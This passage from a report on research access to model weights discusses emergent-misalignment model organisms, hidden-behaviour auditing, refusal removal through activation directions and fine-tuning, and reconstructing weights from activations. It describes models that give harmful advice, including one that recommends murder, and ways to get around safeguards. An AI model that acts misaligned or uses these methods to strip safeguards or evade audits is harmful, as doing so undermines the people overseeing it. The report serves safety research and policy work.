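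Weights also let researchers study what happens inside a model. As text passes through it, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. Researchers record these to find out where a behaviour comes from, and change them to see whether the behaviour goes away. An ordinary chat page shows only the text the model produces.

Thinking Machines argues that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open weights directly. They found, for example, that a single direction in a model's activations controls its refusals, and that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Attackers can use findings like these to remove a model's refusals, but developers also need them to build stronger safeguards.

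### The CSET study of how papers use open models

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) examined what researchers do with model weights. The study comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It covered eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, and reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named each family in the title or abstract. Of 557 papers, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights. With duplicates removed, the count was 242 of 516.

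| Use | Share of the 258 papers | Possible through a closed model's API? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | To a limited extent |
| Examining internals | 27% | To a limited extent |
| Compressing the model | 27% | No |
| Other modifications | 16% | No |
| Continued pretraining on large amounts of text | 8% | No |
| Combining models | 8% | No |
| Testing models on different hardware | 1% | No |

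Many papers did several of these things. Researchers in Singapore, for instance, examined Llama 2 and Mistral to find the layers that mattered most for safety, then edited those layers to make the models harder to trick into giving harmful answers.

For comparison, Miller and colleagues looked at 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3, whose weights are private. All of the researchers prompted the model, and none fine-tuned it. A separate search found eight papers in which researchers had fine-tuned older GPT models through OpenAI's API. That service let users change a few settings and showed them little of what the training did. During the CSET study, OpenAI halved the limit on uploaded training data from 1 GB to 512 MB. A researcher who had planned a project around the old limit would have had to ask for an exception.

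The study is good evidence that weights make more kinds of research possible. It is weaker evidence of how much research needs them, because Miller and colleagues deliberately left out papers that only prompted an open model. They also studied popular base models. If a group withholds a fine-tune of Llama 3, other researchers can still compress Llama 3, retrain it or examine its internals. They lose only the chance to study what the fine-tuning changed.

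Researchers face obstacles besides availability. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, surveyed 184 papers on the internals of language models. Among those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, even after much better open-weight models had come out. The team suspects that the cost and engineering of running large models deter researchers. A small model with an interesting flaw may therefore be more useful to a university laboratory than a large one.

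### Publishing flawed models on purpose

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) set out to supply such models in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. In emergent misalignment, which Costa and Vicente also studied, narrow harmful training makes a model behave badly in general. The researchers who discovered the effect had surveyed experts beforehand, and the experts hadn't expected it. The discoverers' most misaligned open-weight model, a version of Qwen-Coder-32B trained to write insecure code, gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time. A third of its answers were incoherent, which made the effect hard to study.

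Turner and colleagues replaced the insecure code with three sets of ordinary questions paired with harmful answers, covering bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. They fine-tuned nine models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, and asked the fine-tuned models eight open-ended questions. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

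| Model and training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Coder-32B, insecure code (the earlier model) | 6% |
| Qwen 32B, the three new datasets | 18–39% |
| Qwen-14B, all weights trained | Up to 36% |
| Qwen-14B, a single adapter of rank 1 | 9.5–21.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B, all weights trained, three passes through the data | About 10% |
| Llama-1B | Up to 9% |

The new Qwen 32B models were incoherent less than 1% of the time. In a layer with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, a rank-1 adapter would hold only 16,384 numbers, so researchers looking for the cause of the misbehaviour have very little to search.

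The group published its code, its datasets and all the fine-tuned models to speed up other people's work.

#### What others did with the release

Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used six of the models to test a method for finding what has been trained into a model. They ran 10,000 text samples through each fine-tuned model and its base, and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. When they translated this difference into words for a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and "options", although the samples were general web text.

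Across 33 altered models from several sources, an AI agent with this information identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. The test requires the activations of both models, so nobody could have run it on a withheld checkpoint.

Minder and colleagues also found a problem with model organisms. They suspect that the traces are so easy to read because the training examples all resemble each other, and mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces. A detection method that succeeds on such organisms might fail on a model that acquired its flaw in more varied training. Published models made it much easier to establish this problem, which is a useful warning for groups that make model organisms.

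Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used the datasets instead of the weights. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on each of the three datasets, and the resulting models gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time. They then looked for the attention heads responsible (components that carry information from one part of a text to another). Three of the 368 heads ranked among the top five in all three models. Replacing the output of the top five heads with the base model's cut misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model, from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model, and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model. These rates are rough because they come from only nine prompts.

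Some people doubt that emergent misalignment is as general as Turner and colleagues believe. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models and describes it as mainly a problem of models with over 200 billion weights, whereas Turner's group found some in all nine of its much smaller models. A commenter on the group's announcement objected that the misbehaviour hadn't spread very far, since the training and test questions both asked for advice. Turner's group replied that the change from recommending the wrong vitamin to recommending murder was large enough to count. Because the models are public, sceptics can download them and test them with other kinds of questions.

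#### How much of this needs the file

Anthropic's AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours that followed the auditing-game replication, suggests that some auditing can be done without the full weights. The researchers had an AI agent investigate each model and counted a success if any of its ten guesses described the hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the most effective tool, in which a second model wrote many opening passages and the model under investigation continued them as plain text rather than as chat replies.

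Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models, but the best text-only tools did better overall. A host could therefore offer the most successful method without releasing the weights, as long as it let users bypass the chat format. But the researchers needed the weights to make this comparison, since they had to try both kinds of tool on the same models.

### Deciding whether to publish a flawed model

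Turner and colleagues published their models because the existing ones were poor research material and theirs were better. But a group in their position also has to consider whether criminals would use the models, whether someone would mistake one for a normal chatbot, and where the training data might end up.

Criminals have little use for a model that gives bad medical advice. Someone who wants help with a crime can download one of the thousands of uncensored models, which comply more readily and don't give the user bad advice on purpose. The model is more likely to harm an unsuspecting user, but that user should notice the problem fairly soon if the model misbehaves in up to 40% of its answers to open-ended questions. A model organism trained to hide its flaw could do such users more harm.

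Readers of the announcement pointed out that the group had put its harmful examples online as plain text, where a company's web scraper might collect them and the company might train a future model on them. The researchers thought harm was unlikely, but they compressed the files and later encrypted them, printing the password in the instructions. A person can still open the files in a minute, but a scraper probably won't.

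In a less obvious case, a group should ask what its checkpoint offers an attacker beyond the best public substitute, how long an ordinary user would take to notice the flaw, how many researchers would use the weights, and whether a retrained copy would be enough for them. The answers support publishing Turner's models. The case for publishing BadLlama, the 2023 model that followed nearly all harmful instructions, is weaker because other researchers could confirm the main finding on uncensored models that were already public. If a model breaks into networks better than any public one, that advantage to attackers would probably be enough reason to withhold it, whatever the other answers were.

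If anyone can rebuild a model in two hours, the arguments for and against withholding it are both weaker, because withholding hardly hinders misusers or, as Haseeb and Tahir's work illustrates, researchers. Publishing the weights then mainly ensures that everyone tests their methods on the same model. This is still useful because a new detection tool that beats an old one on a slightly different model may have done so only because that model was easier.

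### Five ways to give partial access

A group that doesn't want to publish a checkpoint can still let some people work with the model. It can give the file to selected people, or keep it on a server and control what outsiders do with it there.

| Form of access | Who holds the weights | What the group can log | What it can revoke | Research it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release on request | The group and each recipient | Who received a copy | Nothing it has already sent | Any |
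| Gated download | The group, the hosting site and everyone approved | Which accounts downloaded it | Future downloads | Any |
| Hosted queries | The group or its host | Questions and answers | All access | Tests of behaviour |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The group or its host | Training data and settings as well | All access, including to the new versions | Studies of how training changes behaviour |
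| Supervised access to internals | The group or its host | Each operation on the model | All access | Most work on activations |

#### Handing over the file

Releasing a model on request suits a small group with no money for servers. The group can ask why someone wants the model and have them sign an agreement. But somebody has to answer requests, and the student who trained the model may have left by the time one arrives. The group may also favor researchers it knows. And any recipient can leak the file, as happened with LLaMA.

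Gated download moves the same process to a hosting site, where visitors fill in a form and accept conditions before they get the file. The conditions are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, although the licence explicitly forbade it. A university laboratory is unlikely to enforce its conditions better than Meta did. The form does at least give the group a list of people to warn if it later finds that the model is more dangerous than expected.

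#### Hosted queries

When outsiders can only send questions, the group keeps the usual controls of a hosted model. But Solaiman and colleagues warn that people can steal access keys, and that honest users may not want the host to read their questions. An auditor looking for a flaw has good reason to keep the tests secret from the group that made the model.

Hosting also costs money for as long as anyone needs the model. At $2 an hour, keeping one H100 running for a year costs $17,520, many times the cost of training a small model organism. A group can save money by starting the server only when someone asks, but if it permanently shuts the server down, nobody can repeat the published tests.

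Better query access can make up for some of what outsiders lose. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) suggest letting evaluators read a model's step-by-step reasoning and question a helpful-only version with the filters switched off. A host can also share the probability the model assigned to each word, which makes measurements more precise. But those probabilities can help an outsider work out the model's size and design. A malicious evaluator could also use the helpful-only version to plan a real attack.

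#### Hosted fine-tuning

Some hosts let users train a model without downloading it. Thinking Machines' service, Tinker, accepts users' own training loops and loss functions (the formulas that training is meant to minimise) as well as their data, so it allows much more experimentation than the OpenAI service in the CSET study.

The weakness of hosted fine-tuning is that users can train away the safeguards. Miller and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's service to weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with a handful of examples. Training on more than 50,000 harmless examples also weakened them, so screening for harmful data wouldn't have caught everything. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists detecting disguised harmful data as an unsolved problem. It also explains that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as a trial run for open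 release might choose not to screen at all, to see what people do when nothing stops them.

#### Supervised access to internals

Outsiders can study a model's activations without holding its weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built a shared service for this purpose, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop, such as an instruction to set three neurons to a fixed value. The software turns the experiment into a description of the calculation and sends it to a server where the model is already loaded. The server makes the change while the model is running, then returns only the values the researcher asked to save. Many researchers can share one copy of the model this way. *eDIF* (2025) describes a project to build a European counterpart.

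NDIF runs open-weight models, mainly so that researchers don't need their own hardware, but a group could host a private checkpoint in the same way. It would have to monitor what users download from the server. If a layer computes Wx, a user who can save both x and Wx for enough different inputs can solve for W. If W has 8,192 columns, 8,192 linearly independent inputs are enough in principle, and each token of a text supplies one. Rounding errors would make this harder in practice. If the checkpoint is a fine-tune of a public base model, the user already knows W and needs only the correction BA.

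A developer can also keep a few layers of a model on its server and let users run the rest, but this has a similar problem. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that attackers in experiments with this setup have easily reconstructed small private portions of a model. Researchers don't yet know how much harder it is to reconstruct large portions.

Charnock and colleagues think that companies could manage most of these risks with precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, records of every operation, confidentiality agreements, and on-site rooms where reviewers read sensitive documents. Companies may lack the staff to run all this. In practice, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders' access to the internals of leading closed models is highly limited and at the developer's discretion. Time is short even for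 simpler tests. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Widening access in stages

Thinking Machines wants to offer several of these forms of access to the same model. It published its scheme shortly after releasing Inkling's weights, so the scheme matters mostly for its later, more capable models. Defenders would get early query access to find weaknesses in their systems and patch them. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model into protective tools, and vetted safety researchers could study its internals. The public would get monitored access before the company decided whether to release the weights.

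OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages too, but it couldn't take back the weights it released at each stage. Under Thinking Machines' scheme, the company can withdraw the model at every stage except the last. It says that a model may never reach that stage, and that it will widen access only when the evidence supports it. It hasn't yet said what evidence would be enough, what would make it stop, or how to measure whether society is ready. The company says it will publish more detailed criteria, but until it does, outsiders can't tell whether it has paused a release out of caution or for commercial reasons.

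The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) lists staged release as one of a larger set of measures. Some change the model, for example by filtering its training data. Others are external, such as content filters. The rest are procedures, including staged release, checks on who the users are, audits with full access to the model, detailed documentation, withdrawing a model and replacing it with a safer one, and not releasing the weights at all.

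The institute's researchers consider two measures especially important, filtering the training data and full-access audits, though they describe their ratings as best guesses. Before the developer decides whether to release a model, a full-access audit lets outsiders fine-tune it as an attacker would. Such an audit would suit a group that suspects its checkpoint is dangerous but lacks the expertise to find out. But the toolkit is aimed at developers of powerful models, and a university group with a small fine-tuned model may struggle to interest an auditor.

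### Why a public base undermines partial access

All five forms of access protect the group's own copy, some much better than others, but none makes it more expensive to train another one. Haseeb and Tahir made their misaligned models without anyone's permission, because Alibaba had published the base model and Turner and colleagues had published the datasets. If Turner's group had kept its weights on a closely guarded server and released everything else, Haseeb and Tahir could still have done their study, and someone intending misuse could still have trained the same models.

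Restricting the datasets as well would have slowed an imitator, but probably not by much. GPT-4o wrote the harmful answers, and the group's paper describes the kind of answers it wrote, so a determined imitator could use a language model to write a new set.

Hosted access can make a model easier to replicate, because users can train a copy on its answers. Kane and colleagues trained each of their organisms on about 7,200 examples. If a host allowed 100 questions a day, one user would need 72 days to collect that many answers, and someone with ten accounts would need about a week. A copy trained on those answers might miss a rare or hidden behaviour, but it could easily pick up a common one.

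Partial access can be more useful to a group whose data or training outsiders can't reproduce. The security company in the earlier example, with its confidential break-in reports, could let vetted defenders query its model on a server. It would still have to limit how many answers each defender received.
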